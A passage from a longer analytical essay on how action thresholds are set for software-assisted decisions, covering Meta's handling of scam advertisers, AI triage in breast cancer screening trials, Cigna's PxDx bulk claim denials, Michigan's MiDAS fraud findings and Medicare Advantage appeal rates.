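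Suppose the penalty prevents a share x of the harm a fraudster would do, and costs an honest advertiser a share y of what a ban would. A ban is then better than a penalty when

p/(1 − p) ≥ (b/h) × (1 − y)/(1 − x).

If x and y are equal, the right threshold for a ban doesn't change. Suppose instead that the penalty prevents 80 percent of the harm and costs honest advertisers only 20 percent as much as a ban. Then 0.95 is the right threshold if a wrongful ban is 4.75 times as bad as a missed fraudster, which is much more plausible than the 19 times required without the penalty.

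The opposite is also possible. A shop with thin margins may stop advertising when the price rises, while a fraudster who never ships anything can afford to pay more. Stone didn't say how much scam reports fell, so we can't tell which is closer to the truth.

### Why the threshold goes up

Unlike a vendor paid per resolved conversation, Meta forfeits income when it acts, and victims bear most of the harm if it doesn't. Both push its threshold up. Meta's safety staff estimated in May 2025 that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States, and Lazarus (2025), in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic*, links these to more than $50 billion in losses. (The estimate covers unpaid posts and messages as well as ads.)

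Suppose Meta makes a profit of $900 from an advertiser, and a wrongful ban costs it another $1,000 in appeals and goodwill. A fraudster takes $10,000 from victims, and Meta loses a tenth of that, $1,000, through fines and lost trust. If p is the probability that the advertiser is a fraudster, a ban costs Meta $900 + (1 − p) × $1,000, while doing nothing costs it p × $1,000. Meta gains from the ban only if p is at least 0.95. If a wrongful ban also costs the honest advertiser $8,100, it does $10,000 of harm in total, the same as a missed fraudster, and the threshold counting everyone's losses is 0.50. If Meta's profit from the advertiser were above $1,000, Meta would lose money by banning even a certain fraudster.

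These figures are invented, and Meta's real loss from a ban may be smaller because another bidder takes the empty slot. But the documents show that Meta weighed lost revenue. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15 percent of Meta's revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. Revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake also counted towards the limit. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. Four scam campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month, so two months of their revenue would have nearly reached the limit.

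Stone replied that the 0.15 percent came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's other targets partly support this. The company planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1 percent in 2024 to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025 and 5.8 percent in 2027. The first cut is much larger than 0.15 percent of revenue, so Meta either expected other advertisers to replace most of the lost income or was prepared to exceed the limit.

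Even a soft limit on lost revenue makes large accounts the hardest to ban. According to a 2024 document, Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times. Some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay active.

Waiting for eight flags before banning an advertiser could be consistent with the 95 percent rule. If an advertiser starts with a 50 percent chance of being a fraudster, and each flag is independent and 1.5 times as likely for a fraudster, eight flags raise the probability of fraud to 96 percent. Five hundred such flags would leave almost no doubt. A large account runs more ads and so collects more false flags, which would justify a limit on flags per ad. But a large fraudster also reaches more victims, which is a reason to act sooner.

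### Fines that are too small, and one that wasn't

Meta expected regulators to fine it up to $1 billion over scam ads, according to one internal document. Another, from November 2024, put Meta's revenue from scam ads that "present higher legal risk" at $3.5 billion every six months and concluded that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. The same document says Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was Meta's policy.

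A fine gives Meta a reason to lower its threshold only if the fine grows with each fraudster that Meta misses. If Meta expects to pay $1 billion whatever it does, the fine gives it no reason to ban one more suspect.

Taiwan required Meta to verify the identity of all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied. Taiwan's digital ministry says investment scam ads fell by 96 percent, though it had also introduced its own scanning system and a way for citizens to report ads. In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29 percent in the places that required it.

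Verification gives Meta better information about advertisers and makes it harder for a banned one to return, so it can reduce fraud without more wrongful bans. But Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 percent of its revenue, and decided to do it only where the law required. Meta also found in experiments that its systems showed the ads blocked in Taiwan to more people in other countries, which offset some of Taiwan's improvement.

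### Fewer complaints

Meta said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent worldwide in 18 months, and that it had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025. Stone called the documents "a selective view" and said that users, legitimate advertisers and Meta did not want scams on its platforms.

Fewer scams are a plausible reason for the 58 percent fall in user reports, but users may also have stopped reporting. In 2023, safety staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of valid reports about fraudulent messages. The number of removals is even harder to interpret. It would rise if scammers submitted more ads, and it can't be compared with the 15 billion scam ads a day, because that figure counts each time a user sees an ad.

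### The crackdown on Chinese advertisers

Meta sharply reduced banned advertising from China when it tried to. Chinese companies can advertise to foreigners on Facebook even though people in China can't use it. These companies paid Meta more than $18 billion in 2024. The second Reuters investigation, by Horwitz and Tham in December 2025, found that Meta attributed about 19 percent of this revenue to scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9 percent in the second half of 2024.

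A document from late 2024 says the team then had to "pause" its work after a change in strategy and "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg). Meta disbanded the team and let new Chinese advertising agencies onto its platforms again. By mid-2025 the banned share had risen back to about 16 percent. At 2024 revenue levels, that seven-point increase is worth about $1.3 billion a year.

Stone said the team was always temporary, that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure, and that the instruction was to redouble efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Meta also said it had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners in 18 months. This doesn't explain why the share rose again. The timing suggests that weaker enforcement was at least partly responsible, though scammers may also have adapted. In February 2025 managers decided not to bring Chinese advertisers into line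 with the rest of the world, which Stone described as a way to focus on the most serious harms.

Lowering the ban threshold would not have been enough, because many Chinese ads had special protection. When Meta's systems flagged an ad from one of its main Chinese agencies, the ad stayed up until a person had reviewed it. If reviewers were busy, the review could take days or never happen. According to one document, scammers could reach a huge audience in that time. Waiting for human review protects honest advertisers from mistakes, but Meta didn't have enough reviewers.

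Horwitz tested this protection by running ads that promised a return of 10 percent a week. He placed them through intermediaries with access to the Chinese agencies' accounts, and they reached more than 20,000 people. In an earlier test without such an account, Meta's systems shut the ads down immediately.

In May 2025 staff examined 800 accounts that had spent $28 million on rule-breaking ads in a month, more than three-quarters of it from protected accounts. When asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, an employee answered that "the revenue impact is too high". The team proposed closing only accounts responsible for $2.8 million, a tenth of the total, which human reviewers had found ran almost nothing but banned ads. Meta told Reuters that the figures weren't final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts. Rob Leathern, who used to run advertising integrity at Meta, told Lazarus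 that a platform can measure each partner's violations and "just fire your worst-performing customers".

### The lawsuits

The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, in the first case brought by an attorney general over scam ads, according to the Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *V.I. Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Meta to Protect Children*. Simon (2026) reports in *Meta Seeks to Halt USVI Discovery Even After $18B Settlement* that the case was still unresolved in September 2026. The Consumer Federation of America sued in April and California's Santa Clara County in May. The county alleges that Meta can adjust the volume of scam ads to reach revenue targets, according to Insurance Journal's *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). It makes this claim "on information and belief" and has yet to prove it.

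On 22 October Rhode Island became the first state to sue. Horwitz and Paul (2026) report in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* that the state wants a penalty for each violation, repayment to consumers and the surrender of Meta's profits from the ads. Penalties for each violation would resemble Taiwan's fines more than a single settlement would. Meta calls the case "unfounded" and says it removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year. The day before Rhode Island filed, a judge in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case over users' privacy, 25 times the most that Meta had expected to pay in fines for scam ads.

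Private plaintiffs have done badly in court. A federal judge threw out two proposed class actions over investment ads that had cost people nearly $30 million, because federal securities law bars such claims under state law (Law360, *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*). Another judge dismissed a case about fraudulent property ads (MediaPost, *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*, 2026). In an appeal by Facebook users who lost money, Meta argues that its terms of service don't promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content away from users (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026). People are still filing cases, including one in November (Richards, *Meta steered crypto scam victims toward fake recovery ads*, 2026). Unless victims start to win, they will keep bearing most of the loss from each fraudster Meta fails to ban, and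 Meta's share will depend mainly on what states and regulators can recover.

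## Sorting mammograms by risk score

When a public breast screening programme misses a cancer, the health service that runs it usually has to treat the cancer later, at greater cost, whereas strangers bear most of the loss when Meta fails to ban a fraudster. Some screening programmes now use software risk scores to decide how many radiologists look at a mammogram. Researchers in Sweden tested one threshold for this decision in a randomized trial of about 106,000 women.

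### One radiologist or two

In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. If either suspects cancer, a consensus meeting or a third reader usually decides whether to recall the woman for more tests, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* cites a meta-analysis in which the second reading found 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women.

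More than 99 percent of screening mammograms show no cancer, so second readers spend nearly all their time confirming negative results. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists.

The Swedish trial, MASAI, ran at four sites from April 2021 to December 2022. Its software, Transpara, gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Roughly a tenth of examinations get each score, so the score is a rank, not a probability of cancer. One radiologist read each examination scoring 1 to 9, and two read each one scoring 10. The software flagged scores of 9.8 and above as extra high risk, and radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, cancers were unevenly distributed across the scores.

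| Risk score | Radiologists | Share of examinations | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | one | 76% | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | one | 16% | 4.7 |
| 10 | two | 7% | 72 |
| 9.8 and above (part of 10) | two | 1% | 278 |

In this trial, the software acted alone only when it decided that an examination did not need a second radiologist, and it never cleared anyone by itself. Its confidence that an examination is normal falls as the risk score rises, so moving the cut-off from 10 to 9.8, for example, would have lowered the action threshold.

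Lång and colleagues chose 10 because cancers become much more common at that score. In earlier studies of the same software version, examinations scoring 10 had contained 87 to 90 percent of the cancers that radiologists found at screening. The 9.8 cut-off was set to pick out the top 1 percent of examinations, based on the observed spread of scores. Neither cut-off came from an explicit judgment of how much reading time is worth spending to avoid a missed cancer, but the time needed can be roughly estimated. Suppose a second reader finds one more cancer for every ten that the first reader finds, which is about what the meta-analysis implies. It then takes about 150 second readings to find one extra cancer at a score of 10, about 2,100 at 8 or 9, and about 50,000 at 1 to 7. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, so finding one extra cancer takes 3 hours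 of work in the top group, 42 in the middle one and 1,000 in the lowest.

Hardly anyone would spend 1,000 hours that way. The choice is less clear at 42 hours, and a programme with plenty of radiologists might well want two readers for scores of 8 and above. However, the single reader in MASAI had some help from the software, which marked suspicious spots on images with those scores. The radiologist turned on the marks after first looking at the image without them.

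### Why interval cancers are the test

If the threshold for skipping the second reader is too low, cancers get past the only radiologist who looks. The number of cancers found at screening can't fully show this because it excludes the missed ones, which surface later, often when a woman finds a lump. An *interval cancer* is one that screening missed and doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening.

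Some interval cancers are new or were invisible at the last screening, so many would occur even with perfect reading. In the studies that Lång and colleagues cite, only 20 to 30 percent of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram. Any effect of the threshold is therefore hard to detect, and MASAI needed 100,000 women to look for it.

The results below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening caught.

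| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings, the same reduction as in the interim results. The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly range from a 35 percent decrease to an 18 percent increase.

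Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept up to 20 percent more interval cancers in exchange for the work the software would save. That limit is the closest thing in MASAI to a stated cost ratio. Twenty percent of the interval-cancer rate under double reading is 0.35 per 1,000 women, and the software saved about 920 readings per 1,000 women. At the limit, the programme would have accepted one additional interval cancer for about every 2,600 readings saved, or 52 hours of a radiologist's time. The result was below the limit, but the upper end of its confidence interval was only slightly below it.

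The gain in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks. The published rates imply 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, so most of the gain comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening rather than the 11 fewer that screening missed. Counting both kinds, the AI group had 65 more cancers, although random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number. Some of the 65 are probably cancers caught years earlier than they otherwise would have been, which is the purpose of screening. Others may be due to chance, or may be tumours that grow too slowly to ever cause trouble. Of the 53 additional invasive cancers, 33 were of the lowest grade, though low-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts did not increase. Finding harmless tumours raises measured sensitivity without helping anyone, but it can't lower the number of interval cancers.

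MASAI also changed two things at once. It removed the second radiologist from more than nine in ten examinations, and it gave the remaining radiologist a risk score and marks on the image. The trial shows that one radiologist with this help does about as well as two without it, or better. It doesn't rule out that adding a second radiologist with the same help would have improved the results.

The radiologists recalled only 39 percent of the women the software flagged as extra high risk, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. In the interim results, 72 percent of those they recalled had cancer.

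### A "normal" label in Germany

A larger German study, PRAIM, kept both radiologists and used thresholds to direct their attention. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software, from the Berlin company Vara, sorts examinations with two cut-offs. It labels the least suspicious ones "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious ones, it shows nothing until a radiologist marks the examination as clear, then displays an alert with the location of the finding and a prompt to look again. The rest get no label or alert.

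Vara calibrated the cut-offs on older German mammograms so that about 60 percent of examinations would get the "normal" label and 1.5 percent would be eligible for the alert. These percentages, like the Swedish ones, are shares of the workload.

When at least one radiologist used the software, the programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The alert led to the detection of 204 of the 1,679 cancers found in the AI group.

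PRAIM was not randomized, which matters more than usual because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer and could see the "normal" label before choosing. Some read the labelled examinations in the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the others, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis and reweight the cases. This correction raised the difference from about 0.5 to 1.0 cancers per 1,000 women, so about half of the reported gain depends on the correction being right. Their checks support it, but some of the researchers work for Vara.

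Radiologists also spent less time on examinations labelled "normal", a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 seconds for those without a label. That may be a sensible use of their time, or it may be an early sign that the check is failing. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the software classified as normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the comparison group, where they couldn't see the label in their viewer, they found 25 among 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. The difference could be due to chance, since there were only 45 cancers in all, or to selection, since radiologists chose their own viewer. It is also what one would expect if radiologists read less carefully after seeing a "normal" label.

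### Images that nobody reads

Replacing the second radiologist can save at most about half of the work. A simulation on more than 249,000 Danish mammograms nearly reached that limit, cutting readings by 48.7 percent, though sensitivity fell by 1.5 percent, according to RSNA's *AI as a second reader in mammography*. In Britain, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled two cut-offs for dropping the second reader. One saved 44 percent of the work and missed one cancer that double reading had found. The stricter one saved 37 percent and missed none. (A single cancer is too little evidence for choosing between them.)

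To save more than half, a programme has to leave some images unread. Three studies give an idea of the price.

| | Images no person would read | Fewer readings | Effect on cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, first 80,000 women (own calculation) | Scores 1–7 | about 81% | 6 of 244 lost, or 0.15 per 1,000 women |
| PRAIM, simulated | Labelled "normal" | 57% | 45 of 2,881 lost, or 0.10 per 1,000 women |
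| Córdoba trial | Scores 1–7 | 64% | Net gain of 1.0 per 1,000 women |

The losses in the first two rows are the cancers that radiologists found in images the software would have cleared. They exclude interval cancers, because radiologists had read those images and missed these cancers too.

In PRAIM, radiologists found one cancer among the "normal" images for about every 15,500 readings in the AI group and every 8,600 in the comparison group, both well above the 2,600 readings per interval cancer implied by MASAI's limit. Leaving these images unread would be acceptable by that limit, but the Swedish researchers set it for a procedure in which a person still saw every image. In MASAI, about a quarter of the recalls among women scoring 1 to 9 came from symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. A programme that left their images unread would need another way to act on those reports.

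The Córdoba trial in Spain, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, is the most direct test. According to *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), it applied both ordinary double reading and an AI-assisted procedure to the same 31,301 women. In the AI-assisted procedure, software cleared the low-risk examinations by itself and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Every examination also had the ordinary double reading, so no woman depended on the software alone.

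The AI procedure found 15 percent more cancers but failed one of its safety criteria, because recalls also rose by about 15 percent, more than the trial allowed. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the recall rate rose from 4.8 to 5.5 percent. The extra recalls and cancers must have come from the images that radiologists read with the software's help, since nobody is recalled for an unread image that the software has cleared. The software may have wrongly cleared some images that showed cancer, and the overall increase in detected cancers would hide those misses.

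Chest X-rays are another candidate, but abnormal results are more common. Between 1 and 20 percent of them show something abnormal, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. Software that catches 99 percent of abnormal images would wrongly clear 0.06 per 1,000 mammograms if 6 per 1,000 show cancer, and 1 per 1,000 chest X-rays if 100 per 1,000 are abnormal. Many abnormalities on a chest X-ray are much less serious than a cancer, so a single threshold for "normal" would be a poor fit.

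Regulators have approved narrower uses than researchers have tested. The Transpara version used in the Swedish and Spanish trials is cleared in Europe and the United States, but its intended use is as an aid that radiologists consult while reading, according to *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*. Germany's screening programme follows a binding national guideline and requires readings by two independent radiologists, and Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines to define when software may replace double reading. Lång and colleagues kept the final decision with radiologists partly because the law on software reading alone was uncertain. In March 2026, Elías-Cabot's team still listed the legal questions as a matter for future research. A British trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites is testing the smaller step of replacing the second reader, according to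 Yesil (2026) in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*.

### What kept the cut-off in place

The Swedish researchers wrote down in advance what would count as failure. They could stop the trial if detection fell from the usual 5 cancers per 1,000 women to 3. They also watched the recall rate, because a drop could mean that radiologists were overlooking cancers. The detection limit was loose. The trial could have continued with a rate just above 3, which would have meant almost 80 fewer cancers detected among the 40,000 women in the AI group. The limit on interval cancers was much stricter, but it applied at the end of the trial, and the result came in January 2026, three years after the last woman was screened.

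The limit could be enforced only because Sweden records the cancers that screening misses. A regional cancer registry lists diagnoses regardless of their source, and researchers can link each one to the woman's last mammogram and its risk score. Fin's maker has no such list of customers who gave up, and Meta has to estimate how much hate speech it left online.

Sweden's regions also have a financial reason to avoid missing cancers. They pay for both screening and cancer treatment, and Hernström and colleagues point out that treatment costs rise with the stage of the disease. A region therefore bears a far larger share of the consequences of its errors than a company whose errors harm strangers, though the patient still bears the illness. The region also saves on radiologists this year but pays for late-stage treatment several years later, possibly from a different budget.

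Moving this cut-off would also have saved little work. Only about 3,800 of the 61,248 readings in the AI group were second readings of high-risk images. Abolishing them would have saved another 6 percent of the work and removed a check on a group in which one woman in 14 had cancer. By contrast, two-thirds of the remaining readings in the interim results were of images scoring 1 to 7, so a programme short of radiologists will be tempted to drop those.

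### The same score in another clinic

A programme that copies MASAI's cut-off may not get MASAI's results. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* reports that 10.6 percent of women attending an Australian screening service for the first time scored 10, compared with 7.2 percent in the Swedish trial. A higher share is expected, because first-time attenders are more likely to have an undiagnosed cancer. But the same cut-off would give the Australian service almost 50 percent more second readings. If it had only enough radiologists to give 7.2 percent of women a second reading, it would have to raise the cut-off, and some women whose images would have had two readers in Sweden would get one.

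Google found a similar problem when it tried its mammography software at 12 British sites. In older mammograms, the software had caught more cancers than the first reader. In live use, the images or scores differed enough that the thresholds needed recalibration, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Whoever recalibrates a threshold has to choose what to hold constant, because keeping the workload fixed can require a different setting from keeping the risk of missing a cancer fixed. Researchers often choose the workload. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, describes one simulation in which researchers set the cut-off in advance so that the software would clear about half of all examinations.

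The software changes too. Vara updated its models three times during the 20 months of PRAIM, so "normal" may not have meant quite the same thing at the end as at the beginning. Staffing can weaken the procedure even if the score and the software stay the same. In MASAI, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, and a short-staffed clinic may relax that rule. Lång and colleagues also warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely too much on the software over time.

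Waiting three years for interval cancers is too slow a check on software that changes every few months. Lång and colleagues are storing the trial's mammograms so that they can run updated versions of the software on them and compare the scores with what later happened to each woman. A programme could do this before installing an update to see how many mammograms with known cancers would go to one reader instead of two.

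## Insurance claims and benefit cases decided in bulk

An insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for treatment usually learns of the mistake only if the patient appeals, which few patients do. It has no equivalent of Sweden's cancer registry, which eventually shows which mammograms were misread. Software has also made claims much easier to refuse. The American health insurer Cigna and Michigan's unemployment agency both used it to decide tens of thousands of cases on very little evidence.

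### Fifty denials in ten seconds

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer denies it on medical grounds. Normally a nurse screens the claim, then a medical director, who is a doctor employed by the insurer, decides. Former executives told ProPublica, which investigated Cigna in 2023 with The Capitol Forum, that processing a denial this way can cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna therefore paid many small claims without looking at them.

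Cigna's PxDx system, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, made those claims worth denying. Cigna drew up a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses that would qualify each for payment. If a claim didn't match the list, the software turned it down and passed it to a medical director, who signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

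Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take 40 hours at the average speed. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had handled.

If a full review costs $300, an insurer loses money by reviewing and denying a $200 claim, even when it is certain that the test was unnecessary. If a doctor paid $150 an hour spends 1.2 seconds on each denial, each one costs the insurer 5 cents. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to its list of tests subject to bulk denial. It had been paying every claim for this test without review, and it estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial.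 Cigna acknowledged in its presentation that patients might pay more themselves, but it added the test.

PxDx had no confidence score, so its action threshold was a mismatch with the list. Every claim with the same two codes got the same decision, regardless of how many of those claims were medically justified. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain and took a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and on appeal a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no previous deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified.

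The programmers who approved almost every permission prompt had gradually stopped reading them, whereas Cigna designed its doctors' check to be a formality. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these cases. He defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and argued that reviewing each one by hand would add to the cost of medicine. His argument is reasonable if the list is accurate, but nobody outside Cigna knows how often the list is wrong or how many claims the system approves.

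Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said PxDx did not let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so no patient was denied care. The list could well approve claims that match and deny the rest. But Cigna had already been paying every claim for the nerve test, so adding the test to the list could only produce denials. Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, according to Georgetown Law.

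### Fraud findings without an investigator

Michigan's unemployment agency used software to issue fraud accusations automatically. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) was meant to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The disputed fraud findings date from October 2013 to August 2015.

A federal appeals court described the procedure in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). When MiDAS detected a discrepancy, such as a claimant and an employer reporting different earnings, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, or gave answers that the software classed as unsatisfactory, it recorded fraud. The penalty could be four times the overpayment. To collect, the state seized people's pay, tax refunds and other assets, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of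 Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022).

Failing to answer a questionnaire is weak evidence of fraud. Suppose fraud causes one discrepancy in ten. Suppose also that nine in ten fraudsters don't reply, and that half of honest claimants don't either, because the letter went to an old address or an account they no longer use. Of 100 people with discrepancies, 9 fraudsters and 45 honest people don't reply. A system that treats silence as proof of fraud would be right one time in six.

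The real system did about as badly. Michigan later re-examined every unappealed case in which it had imposed a fraud penalty. The results for cases with an investigator come from SBAM, a Michigan small-business association.

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% |

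The often-quoted 93 percent figure comes from an earlier, partial review that reversed 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

A reversal doesn't always mean the claimant had done nothing wrong, because many people may have been overpaid by mistake, which is not fraud. In the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), just 5 percent of reversals were made because there had been no overpayment. Still, the agency later judged that the software had been right about fraud only 15 percent of the time.

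The rule for banning advertisers justifies accusing people at 15 percent confidence only if missing a fraudster is almost six times as bad as accusing an innocent person. The old legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer implies a threshold of about 91 percent. Because 15 percent is an average, the weakest findings must have been even less reliable. The Michigan agency seems to have trusted the software far more than it deserved, which had the same effect as setting a very low threshold, though probably no one chose to set one.

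Cases that reached an investigator were reversed about half as often as those the software decided alone, though the software may have referred different kinds of cases. Nearly half of the findings in those cases were still wrong, perhaps because the investigators started from an accusation the software had already made.

WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that Michigan announced refunds of $20.8 million that year. In January 2024 a judge gave final approval to a separate $20 million settlement of a class action filed in 2015. Bridge Michigan reports that it covered about 3,200 people, who were to receive more than they had lost. Spread over the roughly 44,000 fraud findings that the state reversed, the settlement would come to about $455 each, paid around nine years late. InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud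 settle for $180K* reports that two of the contractors behind the software settled with four other claimants for $180,000.

### Errors that nobody appeals

Before the state's review, people had resolved only 4,955 of these Michigan fraud cases, about 7 percent, by appealing. Cigna estimated in one document that 5 percent of patients would appeal PxDx denials. Appealing a bill of a few hundred dollars can take months, and many people prefer to pay.

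The best current figures come from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare coverage to 35 million Americans, most of them over 65. The government pays these insurers a fixed monthly amount for each member, so they keep what they don't spend on care, as the Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* explains. The insurers usually require prior authorization for expensive services, meaning they must agree to pay before the patient is treated.

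KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives the overall results for 2024, along with results for the few services that need authorization in traditional, government-run Medicare. The figures for nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay, come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

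| | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Nursing facility admissions, 19 insurers, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% |

Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024 and reversed about 380,000 of those denials on appeal. If the denials that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones were reversed, there would be about 3.3 million mistakes. That estimate is probably too high, as a similar one was for YouTube's removals. KFF points out that a reversal may also mean that the doctor supplied a missing document. The insurers' trade association, AHIP, made a similar objection to the inspector general's findings, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

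UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, reversed 99.7 percent of the nursing facility denials that its members appealed. Healthcare Dive reports that the company received 42 percent of all such appeals and was largely responsible for the high reversal rate. But the other insurers still reversed about 92 percent. When nearly every appeal succeeds, whether people get coverage after a denial depends mostly on whether they appeal, and has little to do with whether they need the care.

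Newer figures aren't comparable with the older ones, although they look better. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 percent of standard requests in 2025 and reversed 67 percent of the denials that were appealed. These figures cover only the six largest insurers and exclude urgent requests, and the insurers didn't have to report how many people appealed.

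### What a wrongful denial costs the insurer

An insurer bears the cost of a wrongful denial mainly when the denial is reversed, so it bears less of that cost when few patients appeal. The average nursing facility stay costs traditional Medicare $16,000, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. An insurer that wrongly denies 100 such stays avoids $1.6 million in bills. If patients appeal and win as often as they did in June 2024, the insurer later pays $272,000 for 17 of the stays and keeps the other $1.3 million. At the overall Medicare Advantage rates for 2024, it would pay for 9 of the stays.

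The insurer saves less than $16,000 per stay because it often pays for cheaper care instead, such as nursing visits at home. Patients with wrongful denials may also appeal more often than others, which would raise the insurer's share. But these percentages leave out the harm to patients' health. Patients who appealed waited about six days for a decision, often in a hospital bed, and 17 percent waited ten days or more.

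A higher appeal rate would help patients, but it wouldn't be enough to make an insurer careful. Suppose a request is equally likely to be justified or not, every patient appeals, and appeals reverse every wrongful denial and no others. Denying the request saves $16,000 and leads to an average repayment of $8,000, so the insurer still gains $8,000 on average, minus the cost of handling the appeal. Like a refund to a customer who got a bad answer, a reversal only takes back what the insurer gained from the mistake.

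Denying such a request would only break even with approving it if each reversal cost the insurer $32,000 in total, twice the price of the stay. If only 17 percent of wrongful denials are reversed, each reversal would have to cost about $187,000. Medicare Advantage members can switch insurers, which adds some cost, but many will not need a nursing facility until after they have chosen a plan.

### What is known about nH Predict

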